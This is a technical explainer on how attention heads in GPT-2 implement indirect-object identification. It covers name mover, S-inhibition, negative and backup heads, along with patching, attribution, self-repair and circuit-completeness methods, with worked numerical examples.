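In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits. Not all of these heads attend to the two names, so searching for heads that attend to names would miss some of them too.

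*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) tests the link between attention and effect in EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, which solves the IOI task with 99.9% accuracy. The researchers set a head's attention weight between two positions to 0.99, one head and one pair of positions at a time, and measured the change in the logit difference. The changes that improved the logit difference generally did not involve pairs where the head's average attention was already high.

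This is partly expected, because a head that already gives a token most of its attention can't give it much more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that average attention misses some useful heads than that it produces false positives. It shows that some heads could help but normally attend elsewhere.

Testing every head and pair of positions takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also used gradients to rank the changes by predicted effect. The top 3% contained every change that raised the logit difference by more than 0.60, so testing only those would save almost 97% of the work.

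### Why the name movers attend to "Mary"

Another head can affect a name mover through the name mover's values, keys or queries. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because they already knew the OV matrices copy names. They also expected the keys at the indirect object to contain little information about the task, because that name comes early in the sentence, so they focused on the queries at END.

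The researchers patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Doing this for four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) clearly reduced the logit difference. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first mention of the subject and less to the indirect object. The researchers called these four heads S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, S.

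The researchers then repeated the search from the S-inhibition heads, and again from the induction heads.

| Where the path ends | Position | Heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual vector | END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (help); 10.7, 11.10 (hurt) |
| Queries of name movers | END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of S-inhibition heads | second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Keys of S-inhibition heads | second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
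| Keys of induction heads | "went" | 2.2, 4.11 |

Paths to the queries of the S-inhibition heads and induction heads had no significant effect.

### The position and name signals

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position (P) and one for the name (T). To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences and fitted the results with 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T.

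In the case with a random name and the reversed position, the altered sentence could be "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The repeated name first occurs at position 2, where the original sentence has "Mary". The researchers insert the S-inhibition heads' outputs from this sentence into a run on the original one. The position signal then steers the name movers away from "Mary", while the signal about "Tom" matches neither name in the original sentence. With the position reversed (P = −1) and a random name (T = 0), the formula gives −2.31. The measured value is −1.96, which means the model gives "John" about seven times the probability of "Mary" (e^1.96 ≈ 7.1).

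| Name signal | Position signal | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| Random | Original | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| Other name | Original | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Original | Reversed | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Random | Reversed | −2.31 | −1.96 |
| Other name | Reversed | −3.30 | −3.16 |

Every measured value is higher than the formula's prediction, by 0.28 on average. Something seems to favour the indirect object slightly, regardless of what the S-inhibition heads carry. Adding 0.28 to each of the six predictions brings them all within 0.2 of the measurements.

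The effect on attention supports the same explanation. Wang and colleagues report that the two signals fully account for the average difference between the name movers' attention to the indirect object and their attention to the first mention of the subject. When both signals pointed the wrong way, the name movers attended to the subject and copied it.

These experiments used activation patching instead of path patching. Some heads that write to the logits depend on other such heads, so path patching would have hidden part of the effect by holding these heads fixed.

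### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues also used knockouts to test the circuit, the full set of heads they use to explain the task. When they knocked out every head outside it, the logit difference fell by only 0.46, or 13%. They left the MLPs in place, so this result doesn't mean that the circuit's heads can do the task without the MLPs.

In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, the two should have stayed about equally good at the task. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, so the circuit must be incomplete. The worst sets mix heads from several classes, which makes it hard to tell what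 is missing.

The circuit also differs in size between versions of the paper, with 26 heads in the preprint and 28 in the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues. Both versions group the heads into seven classes. The preprint's appendix lists all 26 by layer and head. Eight of them are backup heads, which the researchers selected using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

### Low-rank channels between heads

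Path patching shows that head 8.6 affects the queries of head 9.9, but not which part of head 8.6's output has this effect. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) looks for this part in the weights. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of components that each read along one direction and write along another. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 such components. They are numbered from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third component of head 8.6.

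To measure how well an earlier head's output matches what a later head reads, the researchers used the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

‖W_1 W_2‖ / (‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖)

Here W_1 is the earlier head's OV matrix, W_2 is the later head's QK matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The order of the product assumes vectors are rows. The score is zero if the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head ignores.

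The scores for whole heads were too noisy to identify the known connections, but splitting each OV matrix into its components made the connections visible. Component 8.6.2's score with head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the other 63 components of head 8.6. The other S-inhibition heads also had single components that stood out.

Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights to remove these components one at a time. They measured head 9.9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Removing one component generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

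They also replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one fixed vector, the direction in which component 8.10.1 writes. Whether the indirect object came first or second, lowering the multiple moved head 9.9's attention towards the second name, and raising it moved attention towards the first. The inserted vector contained nothing from the prompt, so it could not have carried a name. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the position signal works independently of the name.

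Changing a small part of a model's activity can alter the answer in ways that don't reflect how the model normally works, so Merullo and colleagues patched the channels between pairs of similar prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the preferred name in 35% of cases. A baseline from earlier work scored −8% and 0%. A direction trained specifically to change the answer scored 111.5% and 45.1%, so the channels found from the weights came fairly close to it.

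The method found similar channels from the duplicate token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads, but not from previous token heads to the keys of induction heads. It therefore explains only some of the circuit's connections.

### Tracing heads without patching

Path patching needs an altered prompt and several runs for each path. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid both by calculating each component's importance from a single run. Every residual vector x is a sum of parts y_1, y_2 and so on. They define the closeness of part j to the sum as

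max(‖x‖₁ − ‖y_j − x‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's components. A part's importance is its closeness divided by the total for all parts. For example, if (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), their closeness values are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, so their importances are 75% and 25%. The method starts at the final vector, keeps the parts above a threshold, and repeats the calculation for each of them.

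On IOI prompts, this method mostly recovered the heads that Wang and colleagues had found. It also returned several heads that were important on nearly every prompt but are not in their circuit. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for the three-name prompts, these heads and the previous token heads were no longer among the results. They seem to matter for both kinds of prompt, not specifically for finding the indirect object.

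Ferrando and Voita argue that patching results depend too much on the altered prompt. In the task about years, earlier researchers used altered prompts with a year ending in 01. The model still has to pick a later year for these prompts, and the same heads remained important. With a year ending in 00, the heads thought to compare years became less important. Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on 50 IOI prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

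However, the method treats attention weights as constants, so it can show that head 8.6 adds an important vector at END, but not that this vector changes where head 9.9 attends. It also doesn't change the model, so its results still need a causal test.

### Explaining an attention score

Other methods split the attention score itself. Apart from the scaling factor, the score is x_i · W_QK x_j, where W_QK is the QK matrix. If x_i and x_j are sums of parts, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of parts. Kamath and colleagues split the score this way in their analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in July 2025.

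The largest term in an attention score may not explain why a head attends more to one name than another. As an invented example, suppose one part of the query at END adds 4 to the scores of both "Mary" and "John", and another part subtracts 3 from the score of "John" because it is the second name in the sentence. The scores are then 4 and 1, so "Mary" gets about 20 times the weight of "John", since e³ ≈ 20. The 4 is the largest term for "Mary", but "John" has it too, so the difference in weight comes only from the −3.

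Kamath and colleagues still had to find such terms by hand. To test their explanation of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they needed to change the features feeding about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change the inputs to fewer than half as many heads, so they suspect that other heads compensate when only a few change.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights of the heads in the IOI circuit into components and describes what each one responds to. The strongest pairs of query and key components behind head 4.11's attention from "went" to "John" include a query component for tokens that follow a name and a key component for names. For the induction pattern, the main pair was a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow a name. Editing this pair removed the pattern entirely.

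### Tracing attention with singular vectors

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) use the SVD of the QK matrix to split each attention score in GPT-2 small into 64 terms. They treat the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise. Suppose the terms are 9, 4, 2, 1, −1 and −3, for a score of 12. The last four add up to −1, so they count as noise. The remaining terms, 9 and 4, add up to 13, which is close to the full score. In GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer terms usually remained, and often only two or three.

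The researchers then calculated how much each earlier head wrote in the remaining directions. Without the noise removal, many heads seemed to contribute to the queries of 9.9 and 10.0, and the known connections did not stand out. After the noise was removed, head 8.6 was prominent for both, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also appeared for 9.9.

Franco and Crovella traced connections back from all three name movers on 256 prompts. The most frequent connections in the resulting network included 69% of the heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but only 52% of the network's heads belonged to that circuit. The others are not necessarily mistakes, since the original circuit is incomplete. Weakening individual connections nearly always made the model do worse, and strengthening them generally helped.

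This version follows only positive contributions, so it can miss signals that stop a head from attending to the wrong name. It also traces a head only when the head gives a single token more than half its attention.

In February 2026, Franco, Rohr and colleagues introduced an improved method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that uses the attention weights after softmax. It splits each earlier component's output along the directions of the QK matrix and ranks the pieces by their effect on one attention weight. It then removes the highest-ranked pieces until the weight falls below a threshold. Softmax normalizes across all source tokens, so a piece can rank highly by lowering a competing token's score.

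In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject came first. Head 9.9 received very different signals in each group. On "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the subject comes first, four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature that the researchers describe as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 wrote the matching feature at the final "to", which favoured "Kelly" over "Jack". When the indirect object came first, the signals were broader cues about sentence structure.

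This refines the original explanation. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders of the names, which would hide such a difference. They also expected the keys at the indirect object to matter little, which is more plausible when the indirect object comes first, as in the Mary and John sentence, than when it comes second and its position can receive information about the other name.

The later results also suggest that the position signal may distinguish the first name from the second. Wang and colleagues thought that it mainly encodes the distance between the two mentions of the subject, because longer openings did not change its effect. But a longer opening changes neither that distance nor the order of the names, so the result fits both explanations equally well. Adding text between the two mentions would help separate these explanations, because it changes the distance but not the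 order.

The new method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal. It also relies on another language model to write and judge the descriptions of the signals. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed a statistical test of whether their descriptions fit better than chance. Franco and colleagues regard the descriptions as suggestive, not conclusive.

### A checklist for claims about a head

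The table lists the main claims one might make about a suspected mover head, with a suitable test for each.

| Claim | Test | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The head attends from END to the indirect object | Average the attention pattern over prompts from the same template | Other heads with different functions attend there too |
| It moves a large vector from there | Weight the attention by the norm of the value vector, preferably after W_O | Length says nothing about direction |
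| It copies the name | Calculate the copy score, then change the name at the source and run the model | The score alone doesn't show that the head attends to the name |
| It affects the answer directly | Patch only the path from the head to the final residual vector | The path may include MLPs |
| The model needs the head | Knock it out, using reference prompts without the task's information | Other heads may compensate |
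| Another head controls where it attends | Patch the path to its queries or keys, and measure its attention as well as the logits | Several heads may share the job |
| The controlling signal is a position, not a name | Change the position and the name separately | Distance and order may change together |
| A particular feature causes the attention | Split the attention score, then remove the feature and run the model | The largest term may be the same for competing tokens |
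| The explanation holds for all IOI prompts | Repeat the tests separately for each order of the names | Averages can hide different mechanisms |

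## Negative and backup name mover heads

Two groups of heads in GPT-2 small resemble the name movers but don't quite fit the definition of a mover head. Negative name movers attend to "Mary" and make the model less likely to predict her name. Backup name movers can copy names, but most of them contribute little to the answer until a researcher removes the name movers.

### Name movers with the sign reversed

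The negative name movers are heads 10.7 and 11.10. To measure how consistently they lower the logit of the name they read, Wang and colleagues calculated the copy score with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. In effect, this measures how often that name is among the five tokens the head lowers most. The negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The two heads together have a large effect. In a run with only the circuit's heads active and 11.10 already removed, removing 10.7 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07, which multiplied the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.6.

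Value weighting hides the sign of a head's effect. For example, suppose a name mover gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.6 and "John" a weight of 0.1, with the rest going to a first token whose value vector is zero. The value vectors are (5, 0) at "Mary" and (0, 5) at "John", and the head's W_O leaves them unchanged. A negative name mover has the same weights and value vectors, but its W_O reverses their sign. The two heads therefore have the same value-weighted pattern but opposite effects along (1, −1), the direction that favours "Mary" over "John". This example leaves out the final normalization.

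| Measure | Name mover | Negative name mover |
|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted entry for "Mary" | 3 | 3 |
| Norm after W_O for "Mary" | 3 | 3 |
| Contribution weight of "Mary" | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Head's output | (3, 0.5) | (−3, −0.5) |
| Effect on logit difference | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Contribution weights don't separate the two heads either, because the source's vector and the head's output have both changed sign. Only the last measure, direct logit attribution, separates them.

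### Why a model might suppress the right answer

Wang and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. Training penalizes a language model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose there are only two candidates. A model that gives its favourite 99% has a loss of 0.01 when it is right and 4.61 when it is wrong. If it gives its favourite 90% instead, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30. Giving 90% leads to a lower average loss if the favourite is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

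McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary text and proposed a more specific account. They describe copy suppression in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position to the earlier occurrence of that token.
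3. The head lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

In the IOI task, the name movers perform the first step by writing "Mary" at END. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from three-name prompts, the negative heads attended almost equally to the indirect object and the first mention of the subject. The average difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The negative heads therefore attend to "Mary" largely because other heads have already predicted it.

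### Testing copy suppression on ordinary text

The researchers tested this account on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where removing head 10.7 had the greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, all three of these conditions held:

- One of the ten most likely tokens, judging by the residual stream just before the head, had already occurred in the text.
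- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

In one example, a text about Adobe users says they "picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the next word is "passwords". The earlier layers predict another "Adobe", and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction.

The researchers also examined the head's OV weights by calculating what it would write when attending to each token in the vocabulary, using the first MLP's output as the token's vector. In 84.7% of cases, the token was among the ten that the head would suppress most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

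For the QK matrix, the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a position where the model predicts that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the highest-scoring key was the same token. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so this could just mean that the head matches repeated tokens. To test this, they built the queries from the first MLP's output, which represents the token at the current position instead of the predicted one. The match was much weaker, so the head seems to respond to predicted tokens.

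### How much of head 10.7 this explains

To estimate how much of the head's effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept only its contributions from the 5% of source tokens the model predicted most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the source token's own logit.

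They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If D_CS is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_0 is the divergence when the head's direct effect is replaced by an average, the share explained is

1 − D_CS / D_0

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only the sources gave 95.2%.

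The share was 82% when measured by the average change in the training loss instead of the KL divergence. It was 45% when measured by the average absolute change, which doesn't let increases and decreases cancel out. For many other heads, restricting the sources or the output in the same way also preserved more than half of the effect, so a high percentage is not specific to copy suppression. But head 10.7 had the highest score of all the heads in the last three layers.

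A stricter test, which recalculated the head's attention using only the unembedding directions of the tokens in the text, recovered a smaller share of the head's effect, 25%. Grouping related words and fitting a scale and offset for each token raised this to 61%. The evidence that the head suppresses what it reads is therefore stronger than the evidence that a predicted token's unembedding vector alone determines where the head attends.

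These results partly support the hedging hypothesis. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. However, McDougall and colleagues warn that this may be a side effect, and that the head may have formed to correct simple copying by earlier layers. They also found that the head worsened almost as many predictions as it improved.

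### A negative head that helps

A head that suppresses the token it attends to can also help the model if that token is the wrong answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found such a head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, which attends to the second mention of the subject. In the Mary and John sentence, such a head would lower the logit of "John". Path patching showed that head 19.1 contributed more to the correct answer than any other head.

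The paper also studied a task in which the model has to name the colour of one of three objects. In this task, head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token and has little effect. Forcing it to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours raised accuracy from 49.6% to 78.1%.

A negative copy score therefore measures a head's effect on the token it attends to, not whether the head helps with the task. Head 19.1 still doesn't count as a mover head, because it lowers the logit of the word it attends to. But someone searching only for heads with a positive effect on the answer could mistake it for one.

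### What happens when the name movers are missing

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching experiment in the altered model and found that other heads now directly supported the correct name. Both negative heads had also become less harmful, and 10.7 now slightly favoured the correct name.

The researchers selected eight heads as backup name movers. The table shows what each one does before the knockout. The last column comes from a different experiment, with only the circuit's heads active and the name movers already removed. The researchers then removed six of the backups in the order shown.

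| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Change in logit difference when removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Similar to a name mover | 2.11 to 1.88 |
| 10.6 | Similar to a name mover | 1.88 to 1.65 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to IO and S1, and copies both | 1.65 to 1.49 |
| 10.1 | Similar to a name mover | 1.49 to 1.37 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to S1, and copies it | 1.37 to 0.95 |
| 9.7 | Attends to S2; accounts differ on what it writes | 0.95 to 0.81 |
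| 9.0 | Similar to a name mover | Tested separately |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to IO and S1, and copies both | Tested separately |

In their separate tests, removing 9.0 or 11.9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.04.

Backup head 11.2 favours "John" in the intact model, yet removing it after the other heads causes the largest drop in the table. It is in the last layer, so no later attention head can account for the drop, and it has presumably switched to supporting "Mary" once the other heads are removed.

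Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 in two ways. In the main text, they suggest that it copies the subject of a clause, which here would raise the logit of "John". In the appendix, they state that it attends to the second "John" and writes negatively, which would lower that logit. The appendix description fits the data better, since removing the head reduces the model's preference for "Mary".

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are also unusual backups because they cannot respond to the knockout. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so knocking out 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 does not change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. Only the effect of those outputs can change, through later MLPs and the final normalization. The other six backups are in layers 10 and 11, where the knockout can change their inputs.

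### Why other heads take over

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the backup heads. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so a model might learn to work even when some of its parts fail.

But dropout is not necessary for this behaviour. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers and found that another layer often compensated, even in models trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models from several families compensate for the removal of individual heads, including Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small.

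McDougall and colleagues offer a more direct explanation, based on how the name movers affect later heads. For each of 141 names, they used the weights to calculate how a name mover's output after reading the name would change where a later head attends. Negative heads attended more to the name that the name mover had copied, and backup heads attended less. In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers' outputs therefore direct the negative heads towards "Mary" and the backups away from it. Removing the name movers makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backups copy it more.

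The researchers measured each head's direct effect on the logit difference before and after the knockout to estimate its share of the compensation. That share is the change in the head's effect divided by the total change across all later heads. For instance, if a negative head goes from −1.5 to −0.7 and a backup head from 0.1 to 1.3, the changes are 0.8 and 1.2, so the shares are 40% and 60%. In GPT-2 small, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

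It is still unclear which signal suppresses the backups. The name movers write the unembedding direction of "Mary" into the residual stream, but removing this direction from the backups' input hardly changed most of them, so they must depend mainly on something else in the name movers' output.

### A switch or a gradual response

A knockout compares only two states of a model, so it can't show whether a backup switches on when the name movers fail or responds gradually to their output. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied how much of a component's signal they removed. They used pairs of prompts with opposite answers and scaled the signal by a factor λ. The component keeps its normal value at λ = 1, takes the value halfway between the two prompts at λ = 0, and takes the value from the opposite prompt at λ = −1.

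If a later component switched on in an emergency, its contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some threshold. The researchers instead found that contributions mostly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = a + γλ

Suppose a backup has a = 0.6 and γ = −0.6. It contributes 0 in the intact model (λ = 1), 0.6 at λ = 0 and 1.2 at λ = −1. It looks inactive at λ = 1 only because its two terms cancel. A researcher who tested only λ = 1 and λ = 0 might conclude that the head had switched on, although γ was the same throughout.

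Most of the evidence comes from four instruction-tuned models judging whether statements are true. Of the 81 neurons and other weight directions that the intervention could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values well. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fitted the formula, and all seven had negative slopes.

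Ahmad and colleagues conclude that this one rule explains what earlier researchers saw as compensation. The IOI result is consistent with that conclusion, but three heads did not fit, and a straight line doesn't show what causes a head to respond. The line is also compatible with McDougall and colleagues' explanation, since a head that attends less to "Mary" when earlier heads write more of her name would also respond gradually.

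### Self-repair beyond the IOI task

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They replaced single heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text and found self-repair on ordinary text in models of various sizes. Averaged over many tokens, the compensation was usually incomplete. It also varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after they replaced the output of a head that had been supporting it.

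Some self-repair doesn't require any other component to react. Removing a head often shortens the final residual vector, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. If S is the scaling factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss.

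Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call this a rough figure. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalization. The two studies used different tasks and removed different components, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. Normalization cannot fully explain GPT-2 small's backup heads, because their attention also changes.

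Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text even when nothing has been removed. The backups also began moving names in the IOI task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. "Backup" therefore describes a head's role in a particular task, and the same head may be an ordinary mover head on other text.

This suggests that the model doesn't keep a separate set of spare heads. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the first to respond also cancels the signal for the others. This explanation doesn't fit as well with other observations, such as that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have backups.

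### What a small knockout effect means

A head can contribute to the logit difference even if knocking it out causes only a small drop, because another head may compensate. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference, and head B adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 2. Removing either head leaves the total at 2, but removing both lowers it to 0.

A knockout can make a name mover look harmful. Wang and colleagues kept only the circuit's heads active and removed heads 9.9 and 10.0, which left a logit difference of 1.91. Also removing 9.6, the third name mover, raised the difference to 2.11. The remaining heads seem to have more than made up for the loss.

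Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by measuring each head's effect with and without the name movers, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. In the example of A and B, head B's effect grows from 0 to 2 when A is removed, whereas an irrelevant head's effect stays at 0.

In the researchers' version of the IOI experiment, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result was specific to the name movers. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads with similar overall effects, the 94% figure fell to about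 40%, slightly below chance.

The researchers then removed the name movers again, but fixed the outputs of the highest-ranked heads at their values in the intact model so that they could not change in response. The logit difference fell sharply, which is good evidence that these heads cause much of the compensation. The method requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair is less of a problem for finding important heads than for measuring how important they are. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if other heads partly compensate for them. Heads near the cutoff for importance may be misclassified. The name movers are a more extreme case, because the model compensates for nearly all of the effect of removing them.

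### The completeness test

Self-repair also makes it harder to tell whether a circuit includes every head that matters. A circuit can match the full model's performance while leaving out all the backups, since they have little to do until something fails. This is why Wang and colleagues also compared the two with the same heads removed. If F is the mean logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and K a set of heads from the circuit, their incompleteness score is

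|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This score should be small for every K. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one to give the right answer. A researcher who finds one will see it perform as well as the full model. But if K is that entire circuit, removing K leaves nothing of the explanation, while the model still succeeds using the other circuit.

The researchers compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative heads. The simpler circuit came closer to the full model's normal performance, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but it did much worse on the completeness test when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads.

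With 26 heads, there are about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test individually, so the researchers used a greedy search to look for the worst case. At each step, they drew a random sample of the remaining heads and added the one that changed the score most. This search found a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's normal logit difference. It found similarly large gaps for the simpler circuit.

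The larger circuit already includes the eight backup heads, so they cannot be what is missing from it. The paper lists four sets from the greedy search, and each contains at least one previous token head and at least one of the induction heads 5.5 and 5.8. This might mean the model has other ways of detecting the repeated name, but four sets are too few to be confident of that.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) suggests why standard searches miss such alternatives. It distinguishes noising, which puts altered activations into a normal run, from denoising, which puts normal activations into an altered run. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, noising one has no effect because the other still works. Denoising either one restores the answer, so the search can find both. On IOI and two other tasks, circuits found with both methods were more complete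 than those found with noising alone and varied less between repeated searches.

Gong and colleagues added the heads from their ranking to an incomplete IOI circuit, which roughly halved its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24 on their scale.

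## Whether a mover head does one job or several

Most of the evidence on heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 comes from one kind of sentence, the IOI prompt, so it doesn't show what these "name movers" do on other text. A head's OV matrix is the same on every text, so a head that copies names in IOI prompts might copy whatever it attends to. It might instead do unrelated work outside these prompts.

If a mover head has one general role, copying, it should reappear in other tasks that require copying, and everything it does on ordinary text should be a form of copying. A head with several roles should also do some things unrelated to copying.

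The architecture allows a mover head to have several roles. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that an MLP neuron always writes in a single direction, so later layers cannot distinguish its meanings from that neuron's output alone. An attention head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, so it could copy names in some and do something else in others, and later components could distinguish the results.

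### The same heads in a task about colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compares IOI with the task of naming an object's colour. Each colour prompt contains one solved example, followed by a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and a question about one of the objects. GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Head 19.1 of this model has little effect on the colour task. On 1,000 prompts, the model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

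Path patching showed that many of the same heads perform the final copying step in both tasks. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 contribute the most to predicting the right colour, with 28% and 13% of the logit difference, and they also copy names in IOI. The heads' relative importance varies between the tasks, however, and head 18.5 matters much more for names than for colours.

The two tasks differ mainly in how other heads direct the movers. In IOI, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. In the colour task, what the paper calls content gatherer heads attend to the question and pass on which object it is about. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. When they did the same to randomly chosen heads, accuracy was 49.9%.

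To measure the overlap, the researchers took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. This gave 32 heads across the two tasks, and 25 of them (78%) appeared in both. Three inhibition heads and the negative head 19.1 appeared only in IOI, and three content gatherers appeared only in the colour task.

The exact percentage is less informative than the list of heads. The researchers chose 2% because it was the smallest cutoff that included all the heads already assigned to the two circuits, and they acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure overlap. The count also excludes MLPs.

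### Steering the movers without changing them

The inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the listed colours, including the right one. Forcing three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention equally between only the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%, with no new errors. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%.

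The intervention did not directly modify the ordinary mover heads, but it changed how they behaved. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across all unmodified heads, those with larger direct effects before the intervention tended to gain more from it, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

The researchers needed the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that GPT-2 medium can solve the task unaided. But the experiment is good evidence that the movers have a general role, because they respond to inhibition heads in the same way whether the candidates are names or colours. Inhibition head 12.3 also lowers the logits of the words it attends to, though the researchers judged this effect too small to explain the improvement.

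Some of the errors came from mover head 19.15, which attends too strongly to "brown" and promotes it even when another colour is correct. It sometimes copies "brown" from the solved example, which other heads almost never do. A mover head can therefore copy many kinds of word and still favour some of them.

### Capitals, years and larger models

The paper also tests GPT-2 medium on prompts such as "The capital of France is". Seven heads attend to the country and promote its capital. Four of them (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12) are movers in both IOI and the colour task.

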